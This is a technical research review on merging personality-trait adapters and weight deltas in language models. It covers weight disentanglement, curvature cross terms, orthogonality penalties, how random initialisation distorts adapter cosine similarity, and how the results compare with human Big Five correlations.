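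A simpler explanation is that the score has less room to rise than to fall, because unmodified Qwen already scores 5.6 out of 7 for conscientiousness. By the figures in the persona-curvature wiki's *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, adding the conscientiousness axis at one adapter length raises that score by about 0.8 points, while subtracting it lowers the score by about 3.4. A prediction that reverses the sign of the upward effect would therefore greatly underestimate the drop whenever a mixture subtracts conscientiousness.

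### Why the two studies reach different answers

The disagreement is partly about what counts as additive. Baines and colleagues looked mainly at whether each adapter's own trait kept its score when they added a second adapter. The 134-adapter project combined the errors on all five traits into one number and compared it with a noise threshold. By that standard, the unpredictable openness, agreeableness and neuroticism scores in the first pair on Llama would also have counted against additivity. Baines and colleagues give no comparable figure in their summary, so "approximately" could mean a gap of 10% or 40%.

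The models also respond differently to the same character descriptions. The researchers on the second project trained ten new adapters on Qwen3.5-4B from the constitutions of Baines and colleagues, using only the first training stage. All ten moved their own trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait, as the persona-curvature wiki reports. The side effects were large. The table gives each change as a percentage of the room left on the judge's scale, for the two adapters that match the main Llama example:

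| Adapter on Qwen3.5-4B | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion amplifier | +64 | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Conscientiousness suppressor | −20 | −7 | −48 | −33 | −27 |

On Qwen, the extraversion amplifier alone lowers conscientiousness by about 1.6 points, and the suppressor alone lowers it by about 2.2. If these effects simply added together, the combined model would score about 1.8, close to the bottom of the scale. On Llama, the combined model's conscientiousness stayed near the suppressor's own score, so the amplifier seems to have had much less effect on it there. Predictions can be further off when side effects are this large. Each Qwen figure comes from one adapter and 24 answers, so the smaller entries may be noise.

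Dose is a less likely explanation. After the correction, no mixture in the second project changed the weights by more than one adapter length, while two full-strength adapters with unrelated directions change them by about 1.4 adapter lengths. If large doses broke additivity, the Llama pair should have done worse than the mixtures. But an axis shifts the trait more than an ordinary adapter of the same length. At one adapter length, the openness axis raised openness by 74% of the available room, while the separate adapters for high-openness adjectives averaged 27%. The mixtures may therefore have had the stronger dose when measured by behaviour.

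On this evidence, the number of traits in a mixture seems to matter little. The only mixture of three axes had gaps between 50% and 71%, in the middle of the range for pairs. The test used the large collection of adapters only through the five axes, and no mixture combined more than three axes.

The ten retrained adapters would allow a more direct comparison, but the persona-curvature wiki reports their effects one at a time. Adding the extraversion amplifier to the conscientiousness suppressor on Qwen, and scoring all five traits with repeated judging, would show whether the Llama result carries over to a second model. The same five-trait calculation on the Llama scores would quantify how approximate the Llama result is.

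## When the effects of deltas add up

Adding two trait deltas worked roughly as hoped on Llama but poorly on Qwen, so adding the weights doesn't guarantee that their effects on behaviour add up. Researchers have studied what must be true of a network for the effects to add up, mostly using image classifiers. They found a precise condition, but it has to be changed before it applies to personality.

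### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give the condition, weight disentanglement, a formal definition. Write w for the starting weights, D₁ and D₂ for two deltas, s₁ and s₂ for their scales, and f(x; …) for the network's output on an input x. The network is weight disentangled for these deltas if its output splits into separate terms:

f(x; w + s₁D₁ + s₂D₂) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; s₁D₁) + g₂(x; s₂D₂)

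The term g₁ is zero for every input outside task 1, g₂ is zero outside task 2, and g₀ is zero for inputs in either task. Suppose D₁ is for recognising cars and D₂ is for reading handwritten digits. Given a photo of a car, the merged model gives the same output as the starting model with only D₁ added. Given a photo of a dog, it gives the same output as the starting model.

The terms g₁ and g₂ can be any function of the scale, so a strongly nonlinear network can still satisfy the definition. An inaccurate network can also satisfy it if, for example, one delta ruins car recognition but the digit delta doesn't change the ruined answers.

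Real networks only come close to this, and the disentanglement error measures how far they fall short. For each of the two tasks, the merged model labels some share of the test images differently from the model with only that task's delta, and the error is the sum of the two shares. If the digit delta changes 10% of the labels for cars and the car delta changes 5% of the labels for digits, the error is 0.15.

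Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error for CLIP on a 20 by 20 grid of scales from −3 to 3, using 2,048 test images per dataset. The error was very low around the pre-trained weights and rose once both scales passed 1. The low-error region was wider in larger models. They also fine-tuned networks from random weights. These networks averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding eight of their deltas together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. So disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. They tested only one text model, T5-Base, with deltas for film-review sentiment and question answering, and also found a low-error region. Those two tasks have separate inputs, like the image tasks.

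### Traits share their inputs

Personality deltas, unlike image deltas, all act on the same questions. If a question is an input for both extraversion and low conscientiousness, the definition requires the merged model to answer it exactly as the extraverted model does and exactly as the careless model does. That is possible only if those two models give the same answer. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the property only for tasks with no inputs in common.

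The disentanglement error fails for the same reason. It would count an answer as an error whenever the second trait changed it, so a merge that showed both traits perfectly would score badly.

Dropping the requirement of separate inputs leaves a weaker condition that makes sense for traits. The change in each trait score should equal the sum of the changes that each delta causes alone. The 134-adapter project tested this additivity and found a median gap of 53%.

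The weaker condition guarantees much less than the original, under which changing the scale of the digit delta can't affect the model's behavior on cars. The weaker condition allows an extraversion delta to lower conscientiousness by a full point, as long as the drop is the same whatever other deltas are added. The side effect remains, but a developer can predict it and correct for it.

The original condition also requires the merged model to match the starting model on every input outside the tasks. A trait delta can change any reply, so no inputs are outside its reach, and the restated condition doesn't ensure that the model still solves equations or refuses harmful requests as before. The restated condition also constrains only average scores, so two deltas could interact strongly on every prompt and still give the averages that addition predicts, if the interactions cancel out across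 prompts.

Whether the effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the starting model opens 80% of its replies with a friendly greeting, odds of 4 to 1, and that an extraversion delta and an agreeableness delta each triple those odds. Either one alone gives 12 to 1, or 92%. If the two deltas together multiply the odds by nine, the result is 36 to 1, or 97%, while adding the two percentage gains predicts an impossible 105%. The effects therefore add exactly in log-odds, the scale the network uses to choose words, but not in percentages. Judge scores from 1 to 5 have the same problem near either end of the range.

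### The cross term

Deltas can also interact when no score is near its limit. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slopes and curvatures there, gives the size of the interaction. For a score S that varies smoothly with the weights,

S(w + s₁D₁ + s₂D₂) ≈ S(w) + s₁ g·D₁ + s₂ g·D₂ + ½s₁² D₁ᵀHD₁ + ½s₂² D₂ᵀHD₂ + s₁s₂ D₁ᵀHD₂

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which lists how the effect of changing one weight depends on every other weight. Setting s₂ to zero gives the change from the first delta alone, and setting s₁ to zero gives the change from the second. Subtracting both from the combined change cancels everything except the last term:

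gap ≈ s₁s₂ D₁ᵀHD₂

The two terms with ½ cancel because the single-delta measurements already include them. A delta's effect can therefore level off as its scale rises and still add exactly to another delta's effect.

The gap between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects depends on the product of the scales, so deltas add better at small scales. Halving both scales makes the gap about half as large relative to the separate effects. Reversing the sign of one scale reverses the sign of the gap but doesn't change its size, so the cross term alone can't explain a mixture that adds well with one sign and badly with the other.

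Small scales help less when there are many deltas. Five deltas form ten pairs, and at a scale of 0.4 each pair contributes 0.16 of its full-strength gap. If the ten gaps are equal and in the same direction, they add up to 1.6 times one full-strength gap, even though each delta is added at only 0.4 of its full strength. If the gaps have random signs, they partly cancel and the total is about half of one full-strength gap.

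### Why orthogonal deltas can interact

The effects of two unrelated deltas can fail to add up even in a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights, one per layer. With weights of 2 and 5, an input of 1 gives an output of 10. The delta (1, 0) raises the first weight to 3 and the output to 15, and the delta (0, 1) raises the second weight to 6 and the output to 12. Adding the separate gains of 5 and 2 to the original 10 predicts 17, but the merged network outputs 3 × 6 = 18. With both deltas at half scale, the prediction is 13.5 and the output is 13.75, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.25.

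The two deltas have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, but they still interact because the second layer multiplies the first layer's output. The layers of a language model form the same kind of chain. In the formula, the gap depends on D₁ᵀHD₂, while cosine similarity depends on D₁ᵀD₂. Orthogonal deltas are therefore guaranteed to have no cross term only if H scales all directions equally, and in a layered network it doesn't.

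Making merged adapters orthogonal probably removes one cause of interference but leaves others in place. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that the accuracy of merged adapters on image tasks drops significantly as the adapters become less orthogonal. In image experiments for *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced the outputs of merged adapters, such as one for an object and one for a style, to be strictly orthogonal, but the concepts still didn't separate.

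The expansion only approximates the effect of adding deltas. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuned deltas to a first-order approximation of the smallest CLIP model, the accuracy of the eight-task sum fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning had clearly moved the model beyond the range where a first-order approximation is accurate, and second-order terms may not account for the remaining error.

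Curvature can also help a developer. In *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning*, Porrello, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) expanded the training loss, which measures error, instead of the output. They assumed that the starting weights are a local minimum of the loss over all the tasks combined, so H has no downward-curving directions. Under the second-order approximation, a weighted average of fine-tuned models has a loss no higher than the same weighted average of their separate losses. This applies to adapters as well as full deltas.

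The guarantee covers averages, in which the deltas' scales sum to 1. It extends to smaller totals because the starting model can count as another member of the average, with a delta of zero. It would therefore cover five deltas scaled by 0.2 each, but not five scaled by 0.4. The assumption is also hard to defend for traits, because a model that already minimised the loss on dialogues for a given profile would learn nothing from training on them.

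### Measurements in language models

*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* contains the most direct measurement of the interaction in language models. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for tasks such as maths, code and safe answering, on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. They merged them in pairs at scales from 0 to 1.2 and looked at the logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. Their prediction for a merged model was

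predicted logits = logits with D₁ + logits with D₂ − logits of the starting model

They then measured the gap between the merged model's actual word probabilities and this prediction, and divided it by how far the merged model had moved from the starting one. Both deltas act on the same prompts, so this applies the restated condition to the next word. The prediction uses each delta's measured effect at each scale, which removes that delta's own curvature, as the subtraction above does.

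In an experiment on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, all the deltas were rescaled to the same length. Combining a code delta with a random direction left an interaction of 0.1% to 0.5%. The interaction was 2.5% for code with maths and 8.5% for code with safety. For two separately trained deltas for the same task, it averaged 9.3% on code prompts. The random direction probably interacts so little with the code delta because it misses the few directions that affect the network's output.

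These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 53% for traits because the measures differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence used here grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a ratio of 9.3% corresponds to a gap about 30% as large as the change itself, and 2.5% to a gap about 16% as large.

Related deltas interacted most, which is discouraging for combining personality deltas. Trait deltas from one recipe all change the manner of a reply, so they are probably closer to the safety and same-task pairs than to a random direction. The same-task figure is an imperfect guide, though, because adding two nearly identical deltas is almost the same as doubling one. Their cross term is therefore mostly that delta's own curvature.

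A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), traces the interference to a small cross term inside the layers. The term's direction matters more than its size, so even a small one can change behaviour if the later layers are sensitive to that direction.

### Linearised fine-tuning

The cross term comes from second derivatives, so one way to remove it is to train a network that has none. Linearised fine-tuning replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights:

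f_lin(x; w + D) = f(x; w) + J(x)D

J(x), the table of first derivatives of the output, stays fixed while training adjusts D. Adding two deltas at any scales s₁ and s₂ changes the output by exactly s₁J(x)D₁ + s₂J(x)D₂, so their effects on the raw outputs add up by construction.

Even when the effects of deltas add up, one delta can change several traits. If D₁ is the extraversion delta, its linear effect J(x)D₁ can also lower conscientiousness. Trait scores also need not add up, because the model's outputs are turned into probabilities, words are sampled from those, and a judge scores the resulting text. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* points out that linearisation alone does not ensure weight disentanglement, even for ordinary tasks. It proposes sparse fine-tuning instead, which changes only some of the weights.

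Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that linearisation did help on images. The table gives results for three sizes of CLIP after adding eight deltas. Accuracy retained is the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the single-task models' accuracy.

| CLIP model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, linearised | Retained, ordinary | Retained, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 71.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 |
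| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (largest) | 85.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 93.5 |

The largest model gains the least accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight in a large model has to change less, so ordinary fine-tuning already stays closer to the linear approximation. Language models are far larger than any of the models tested, so the benefit for them might be small.

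Training a linearised model takes roughly twice the computation and memory, and the model takes two to three times as long to produce an output. The delta is also fitted to the linearised network, so a developer has to keep running that network after the merge instead of loading the new weights into an ordinary one. This would slow every reply from a chat model, which is hard to justify when a prompt gives closer control of the Big Five traits on the models that Sun and colleagues tested.

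### Training penalties that keep deltas apart

An approach that takes less compute keeps the ordinary network and adds a penalty to the training loss. One kind of penalty limits drift, the change that a new delta causes in the network's activations on other tasks' inputs. For example, the penalty would raise the loss whenever the digit delta changed the activations for car photos. This requires the car photos, which another team may be unable to share.

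Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*. In a linearised network, the average drift that a delta D causes on the car photos is s²DᵀGD, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over those photos. The team that has the photos can compute G once and share it instead of the photos. G has one row for every weight, which makes it far too large to store, so the paper approximates it layer by layer with pairs of small matrices. It also merges the matrices from all the tasks into one set, so that storage and computation don't grow with the number of tasks. It reports state-of-the-art results for adding and subtracting deltas, with experiments on CLIP.

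Applying an unmodified drift penalty to traits would discourage the extraversion delta from having any effect, because traits share their inputs.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, penalise the shape of the delta instead, with a method called OrthoReg. For each layer's matrix of changes ΔW, they add

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. This pushes the columns of ΔW to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another. They argue that two deltas trained separately in this way will then be nearly orthogonal to each other. On the largest CLIP model, OrthoReg raised the accuracy of the eight-task sum from 84.1% to 88.2%, and the merged model matched the separate ones on average. Training on one dataset took 177 minutes, compared with 158 without the penalty and 281 for linearised fine-tuning.

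This idea might carry over to traits better than a drift penalty would. To first order, the effect of the extraversion delta on conscientiousness is g·D₁, where g is now the gradient of the conscientiousness score. If the conscientiousness delta points roughly along g, making the two deltas orthogonal removes most of that side effect. But the proof is only first-order, so it leaves out the cross term.

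It also treats the two deltas as independent random draws, but deltas with a large shared component aren't independent. An adapter can never fully satisfy the penalty, because a rank-8 matrix can't have a thousand perpendicular columns. With adapters on the largest model, OrthoReg raised the share of accuracy retained by only 2 points, compared with 11 for full fine-tuning.

Adapters trained from separate random starting values may also have little similarity left to remove. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared adapters that had each learned the contents of one document and found an average cosine of 0.0066 across 11,175 pairs. Two such adapters would have a cosine near zero even if they learned from identical gradients, so a low value doesn't prove that they learned different things.

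*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) proposes a training method, AURA, that limits the overlap between the subspaces that adapters occupy. With ordinary training, the overlap grew as the rank increased. With AURA, it stayed nearly flat, rising slightly at rank 256. Less overlap does not necessarily make adapters add together better, however. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that merging methods that took geometry into account did not substantially reduce interference between language model adapters, at least for the few models and small numbers of adapters in its experiments.

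No published work seems to have tested any of these penalties on personality deltas. A version designed for traits would add the square of g·D for each of the other four scores to the loss, so that the extraversion delta is penalised only for moving those scores. Baines and colleagues used constitutions to pursue the same aim through the training data, but side effects remained, which leaves room for a direct penalty to do better. Reducing the cross term is harder because it depends on both deltas, so the first would have to be available when training the second.

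## What cosine similarity between two trait deltas measures

Penalties such as OrthoReg are meant to reduce interference between deltas by pushing them toward orthogonality. For trait deltas, cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether interference has fallen, because it depends on the training recipe and, for adapters, the random seed, as well as on the traits.

### Two recipes with opposite results

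Sun and colleagues compared their ten Llama deltas in pairs and found that every cosine was above 0.3, even between deltas for opposite poles of the same trait. The delta that makes Llama outgoing and the one that makes it reserved therefore point partly in the same direction. A cosine of 0.3 is large in a space of eight billion dimensions, where two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001.

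*Persona Cartography* makes the same comparison for ten adapters on the same Llama model, and every amplifier has a negative cosine with its suppressor. Some pairs of adapters had high cosines, which Baines and colleagues took as a possible sign of shared behaviour. They also ran principal component analysis on the ten adapters and the unmodified model, to find the directions along which these points spread out most. On the first four components, each amplifier lay on the opposite side of the unmodified model from its suppressor. This pattern appeared only with recipes in which the teacher wrote both answers.

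The difference between the two groups probably comes from how they trained. Sun and colleagues used imitation, which raises the probability of example replies, and their high-pole and low-pole replies answer the same remarks. The first training step changes one copy of the model to make the high-pole replies more likely and another copy to make the low-pole replies more likely. Anything these two weight changes have in common, such as a push toward short, casual answers, goes into both deltas.

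Direct preference optimization raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its first step moves the amplifier along P − Q, which cancels whatever the two answers share. If the suppressor trained on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, its first step would be along Q − P, and the cosine between the two first steps would be −1. Real suppressors train on their own pairs, and later steps differ in direction from the first, so the final cosine is higher than −1.

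The 134-adapter project allows a closer comparison, because it used both kinds of training for the same traits on the same model, preference training in the first stage and imitation in the second. These figures come from the project's wiki page *Structure of the stage-two adapter space*:

| | Preference stage | Imitation stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine, adjectives at the same pole of a trait | 0.245 | 0.191 |
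| Average cosine, adjectives at opposite poles | −0.081 | 0.123 |
| Share of squared length along the average adapter | 7.9% | 15.1% |

After imitation training, an adjective's delta was nearly as similar to those of its opposites as to those of its allies. The comparison with preference training is imperfect because each imitation run started from a model that already included its preference adapter. Even after preference training, the cosine similarity between opposites was only slightly negative. One reason may be the small imitation term that, according to the project's draft post, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), was included in the training loss. Another is that many of the adjectives at opposite poles, such as "talkative" and "timid", aren't exact opposites.

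The draft post also describes a control in which the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs. Adapters for related adjectives were then no more alike than adapters for unrelated ones, so the trait-related part of these cosines comes from consistent preferences in the data.

### A common part and a trait part

To see what a high cosine does to a sum, write each delta as

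delta₁ = C + T₁, delta₂ = C + T₂, …

where C is the common part that every delta from the recipe contains and T₁ and T₂ are the parts specific to each trait. Suppose every delta has length 1 and the trait parts are unrelated to one another and to C. The inner product of two deltas is then just the squared length of C. With a cosine of 0.35, in the range that Sun and colleagues report, the common part makes up 35% of each delta's squared length and the trait part 65%.

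When five trait deltas of length 1 share a common part with squared length 0.35, adding them makes that part five times as long, so its squared length becomes 25 × 0.35 = 8.75. The trait-specific parts are unrelated to one another, so their squared lengths add to 5 × 0.65 = 3.25. The common part therefore accounts for 8.75 of the sum's squared length of 12, or 73%. If each delta is scaled by 0.4, the common part of the merged change has a length of 1.18, while each trait's own part has a length of 0.32.

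For n deltas with a cosine of ρ, the common part's share of the sum is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five deltas, the common share is 46% at a cosine of 0.145, the average between adapters in the project's imitation stage, and 28% at 0.072, the average in its preference stage. Even a modest cosine therefore produces a large common share when several deltas are added. By the same arithmetic, two of the 32 profiles with opposite poles on all five traits would have merged deltas with a cosine of 8.75/12, or 0.73, so the two models would differ from the original mostly in the same way.

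The split assumes that all the similarity comes from the recipe, but some of it may come from a real relationship between the traits, as human trait correlations would suggest. If the high-extraversion delta were C + T and the low-extraversion delta were C − T, with C making up 35% of the squared length, their cosine would be 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Sun and colleagues found a cosine above 0.3, so either the common part exceeds 65% of the squared length or the two poles' trait parts aren't opposites in the weights.

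The common part also explains why subtracting their deltas went wrong. Subtracting either pole of a trait removes C, but the trait parts should push the score in opposite directions. The average of the two subtractions therefore estimates the effect of removing C, and half the gap between them estimates the effect of the trait part:

| Trait | Unmodified | High pole subtracted | Low pole subtracted | Shift common to both | Half the gap |
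|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 | −1.38 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 | −0.66 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 | −0.75 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 | −1.14 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 | −1.05 | 0.23 |

The trait parts work as intended, because subtracting the low pole always leaves a higher score than subtracting the high pole. But the common shift is larger for every trait, so it hides them. When Sun and colleagues added the deltas instead, the trait parts were stronger, with half-gaps of 1.1 to 1.7 points, and the common shifts ranged from 0.2 to 1.2. This difference suggests that the common part does more damage when removed than when added once, perhaps because a model that answers as an AI without feelings scores low on every trait.

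### What the common part does to behaviour

In the 134-adapter project, averaging all 134 imitation-stage adapters isolated their common part. The wiki page *What the stage-two shared direction does* reports the effects of adding this average to unmodified Qwen at several strengths. At the highest strength, labeled 4, first-person, in-character answers rose to 46%, the share of answers with markdown formatting fell from 96% to 46%, and second-person words such as "you" fell from 22.8 to 12.3 per thousand. When given a prompt about breaking a promise to help a friend move, the unmodified model treated it as a classic social dilemma, while the altered one began, "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now".

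A control mixture added 67 of the adapters and subtracted the other 67, which kept the same length but removed almost all of the common part. Its text differed from the unmodified model's no more than repeated runs of that model differ from each other. The change in manner therefore comes from what the adapters share.

A single adapter contains much less of this direction than the test used. Each of the project's finished personas combines a preference adapter with a quarter of an imitation adapter. In the corrected units from Personality in weight space's *Stage two*, one persona contains the shared direction at a strength of 0.78. (The wiki page gives 0.4, from before the correction.) Five personas at full scale would add up to 3.9, almost the strength at which nearly half the answers turned into character speech. At a scale of 0.4 each, the total would be about 1.6. No answers turned into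 character speech at strength 1, and 8% did at strength 2. No one has reported this sum for the personas. The preference adapters also share a direction of their own that has a similar effect on the text, so the real change could be larger.

The researchers have also run the trait-free test that their draft post listed as pending, repeating the imitation stage five times with a constitution for a helpful, honest assistant with no distinctive personality. These adapters had an average cosine of 0.30 with the shared direction, which is 78% of the trait adapters' 0.39. So most of the common part comes from training a model to narrate itself, whatever character it narrates. The test doesn't show whether other kinds of imitation training, such as the dialogues that Sun and colleagues used, would produce the same direction.

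Of the 134 adjectives, "unemotional" was also the closest to all five trait-free adapters. Their constitution included statements such as "neither warm nor cold", which describes a flat character. Something similar may explain the side effects of the control adapter from Baines and colleagues.

The shared direction adds little to the traits. For 15 traits, the project measured how far each adapter moved its own Big Five trait. Preference adapters averaged 22.3 and full personas 30.3. Adding only the shared direction to the preference adapters closed 28% of that gap at 1.28 times a persona's dose and 1% at half a persona's dose. Neither gain was statistically significant. When someone adds several personas, the part the personas share is mostly a change of style that the person did not ask for.

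### Why random starts make adapter cosines misleading

Within each training stage, the project's 134 adapters all started from the same random numbers, which makes their cosines interpretable. In an adapter's product BA, only the matrix A starts random. According to the summary in *Weight-space geometry*, A moved by only 1.5% of its length during the preference stage, so B holds almost everything the adapter learned in that stage. Every row of BA is a combination of the rows of A. The adapter can therefore respond to only 64 directions, set by A, in each layer's 2,560-dimensional input.

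Suppose two runs on the same trait would, without this restriction, make an identical change to the full matrix. Each run keeps only the part of the change that lies in its own 64 directions. Two random sets of 64 directions in a space of 2,560 overlap on average by

r/d = 64/2560 = 0.025

where r is the adapter's rank and d is the width of the layer. The two adapters would have a cosine of about 0.025 even though they had learned the same thing.

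*Full OCT persona replication* retrained 40 of the traits on the same data from a second random start. The two adapters for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.018, while adapters for adjectives from different Big Five traits averaged 0.0018. Even though the cosine between runs was low, the runs did learn something in common, because each of the 40 new adapters was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133. The pattern of cosines among the traits also matched across the two starts, with a correlation of 0.997. Changing the start shrinks all the cosines by about the same factor and barely changes their order.

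The r/d rule holds only while A stays nearly fixed. In the imitation stage A moved by about 10%, and deltas for the same trait trained from two starts had an average cosine of 0.067, well above 0.025. The project has not explained the excess. It may arise because A moved toward the same inputs in both runs.

*SeedLoRA* reports that adapters trained on the same task from different random starts develop different strengths, and it merges them for that reason. So a correlation of 0.997 between the cosine patterns doesn't guarantee that the two sets of adapters behave identically.

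Two adapters whose weights have a near-zero cosine can still affect behaviour in similar ways. The project's two stages used separate random starts, and the preference and imitation adapters for the same trait have a weight cosine of 0.0002, but their average changes to the model's activations have a cosine of 0.53. The separate starts can't fully explain the low weight cosine, because scaling 0.53 by 0.025 would give 0.013, more than sixty times the measured value. The two stages seem to make quite different weight changes that have related effects.

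Giving each adapter its own random initialization would lower the cosines but wouldn't solve the problem of the part the deltas share. To first order, adding deltas D₁ and D₂ changes a trait score by g·D₁ + g·D₂, where g is the score's gradient, and this sum doesn't depend on the cosine between D₁ and D₂. If each adapter makes the model speak in the first person, those effects can add up even when the deltas are orthogonal.

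Sun and colleagues compared differences between whole models, all trained from the same Llama weights with no random A, so this problem doesn't apply to their deltas. But their 0.3 can't be compared directly with the project's 0.145. The adapters from Baines and colleagues presumably shared a random start, since separate starts would have left every cosine close to zero.

### Removing the common part

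The simplest precaution is to start every adapter from the same random A. This takes no extra compute and makes cosines within the set comparable, but *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* notes that the directions are valid only for that start. *Seeded LoRA* goes further and starts each adapter from the same trained, generic one, so that later runs stay in the same region of weight space. It reports an average gain of 7 percentage points over ordinary LoRA and a mixture-of-experts version on 16 tasks. That is encouraging for merging, but the tasks weren't personality traits, and a common trained start adds another shared component that simply summing the deltas would count several times.

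Deltas measured from a shared start still have a common part, so the next step is to subtract the average delta from each one, which is called centring. Centring the project's imitation adapters reduced the mean cosine between traits from 0.145 to −0.007. Most of that result is guaranteed, because centred deltas must sum to zero. For n deltas of similar length, the average cosine must therefore be about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.0075 for 134 deltas, −0.11 for ten and −0.25 for five. Slightly negative cosines in a small centred set therefore don't show that the traits oppose one another.

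With few deltas, the average is also a poor estimate of the common part, because some of every trait remains in it. For n deltas with an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the expected squared length of the average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. At a cosine of 0.145, this gives 15% for 134 deltas and 20% for 15, matching the project's measurements. Ten deltas with no common part would still give 10%.

Centring may not change which traits look alike. In the project's preference stage, the plain and centred cosines correlate at 0.956, according to Personality in weight space's *Geometry*. It matters more when adding deltas, where the choice of average is important. Subtracting the average of the same five deltas that one is about to add, at equal scales, gives a total of exactly zero. The average has to include all ten poles. If H stands for the sum of the five poles a profile uses and K for the sum of the five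 opposite poles, centring gives

H − 5 × (H + K)/10 = (H − K)/2

Suppose a set of ten deltas contains both poles of five traits, and one pole of each trait is chosen. After centring, the sum of the chosen deltas is half the sum of the differences between each chosen pole and its opposite. For this sum, centring is therefore equivalent to subtracting opposite poles, apart from the factor of one half.

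Subtracting opposite poles is easier to understand because the common part drops out: (C + T₁) − (C + T₂) = T₁ − T₂. If P and Q are the deltas from imitating high-pole and low-pole answers, then to first order P − Q has the same direction as a preference step on pairs of those answers. The subtraction also removes any real trait content that the two poles share. For example, high-neuroticism and low-neuroticism replies may both mention feelings more than ordinary answers do. A single axis also can't represent tendencies that belong to only one pole, such as the spontaneity in the low-conscientiousness constitution.

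Baines and colleagues tried another way of removing the common part. The last of their principal components cleanly separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. They hoped that shifting the adapters along this component would improve them, but the adapters lost their traits. The separation is weak evidence of a bias in the recipe, because any ten linearly independent deltas have some direction along which all ten lie equally far from the starting model. Principal component analysis would tend to put such a direction last, since the adapters don't vary along it. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether centring would work, but it shows that an edit meant to remove a recipe's side effects can remove the trait too.

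Even a successful subtraction doesn't guarantee additive behaviour. The 134-adapter project mixed axes that were already differences between opposite poles, and their measured effects still were not additive.

The method could still help where the common part is large, as it seems to be in the deltas from Sun and colleagues. They applied TIES and DARE to reduce the overlap, but DARE lowers the cosine while leaving the common part in place on average. They name orthogonal personality vectors as future work. Their ten deltas are enough to test the method, since each of the 32 profiles could be built from half-differences instead of single poles. If the cosine is 0.35 and the trait parts are unrelated, five half-differences at a scale of about 1.1 would move the weights as far as five ordinary deltas at 0.4. It is unknown whether the model would still follow instructions at that scale.

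## Do the similarities follow human trait correlations?

Some of the similarity between trait deltas could come from a real connection between the traits. In people, the Big Five are correlated, and someone who is more agreeable than average also tends to be more conscientious and less neurotic. Adapters for related trait words do resemble each other, but adapters for the Big Five don't clearly relate to one another as the traits do in people. The evidence so far therefore gives developers little reason to rely on human correlations to guess which traits will interfere with each other.

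### How the Big Five correlate in people

*The General Factor of Personality* (van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker, 2010) is a meta-analysis that combined 212 tables of Big Five correlations from 144,117 people. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reused its average correlations and reported that they varied little between types of sample or questionnaires.

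In people, all five traits tend to rise together if one replaces neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability are especially closely correlated, and psychologists call this group Stability. Openness and extraversion form a second close group, called Plasticity. John Digman first extracted these two higher-order factors in 1997, from 14 samples with 4,496 people, and called them Alpha and Beta. The two factors also correlate with each other, so van der Linden and colleagues placed a single general factor of personality above them.

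Psychologists agree that the correlations exist. *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017) compared models of the correlations in 21 datasets, and the model with five unrelated traits scored about 0 on two fit indices where 1 is a near-perfect fit. The strength of the general factor is less certain. By one estimate, it accounts for 33% to 76% of the variation in a total score over the five traits, depending on the dataset, with the lowest figure coming from Digman's data.

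Researchers disagree about what causes the human trait correlations. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) describes two explanations. One is that some people are generally more effective socially, which raises all five scores. The other is that some people describe themselves more favourably than others, so the scores rise together even when behaviour doesn't.

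People's general-factor scores predict supervisors' ratings of their work, how much their classmates like them and how often the police arrest them. This supports the view that the factor is a real difference between people, since it is hard to see how flattering answers could produce these results. But the general factor shrinks when researchers reword the questions so that neither answer sounds better, which supports the view that it is an answering habit. Van der Linden and colleagues, who favour the first explanation, reply that this rewording may also remove part of the trait. The general factor is weak in Digman's data, where half of the samples used ratings by teachers or peers instead of self-descriptions. This gives some support to the answering-habit view, but it is only one of the 21 datasets, and the factor may be weak there for other reasons.

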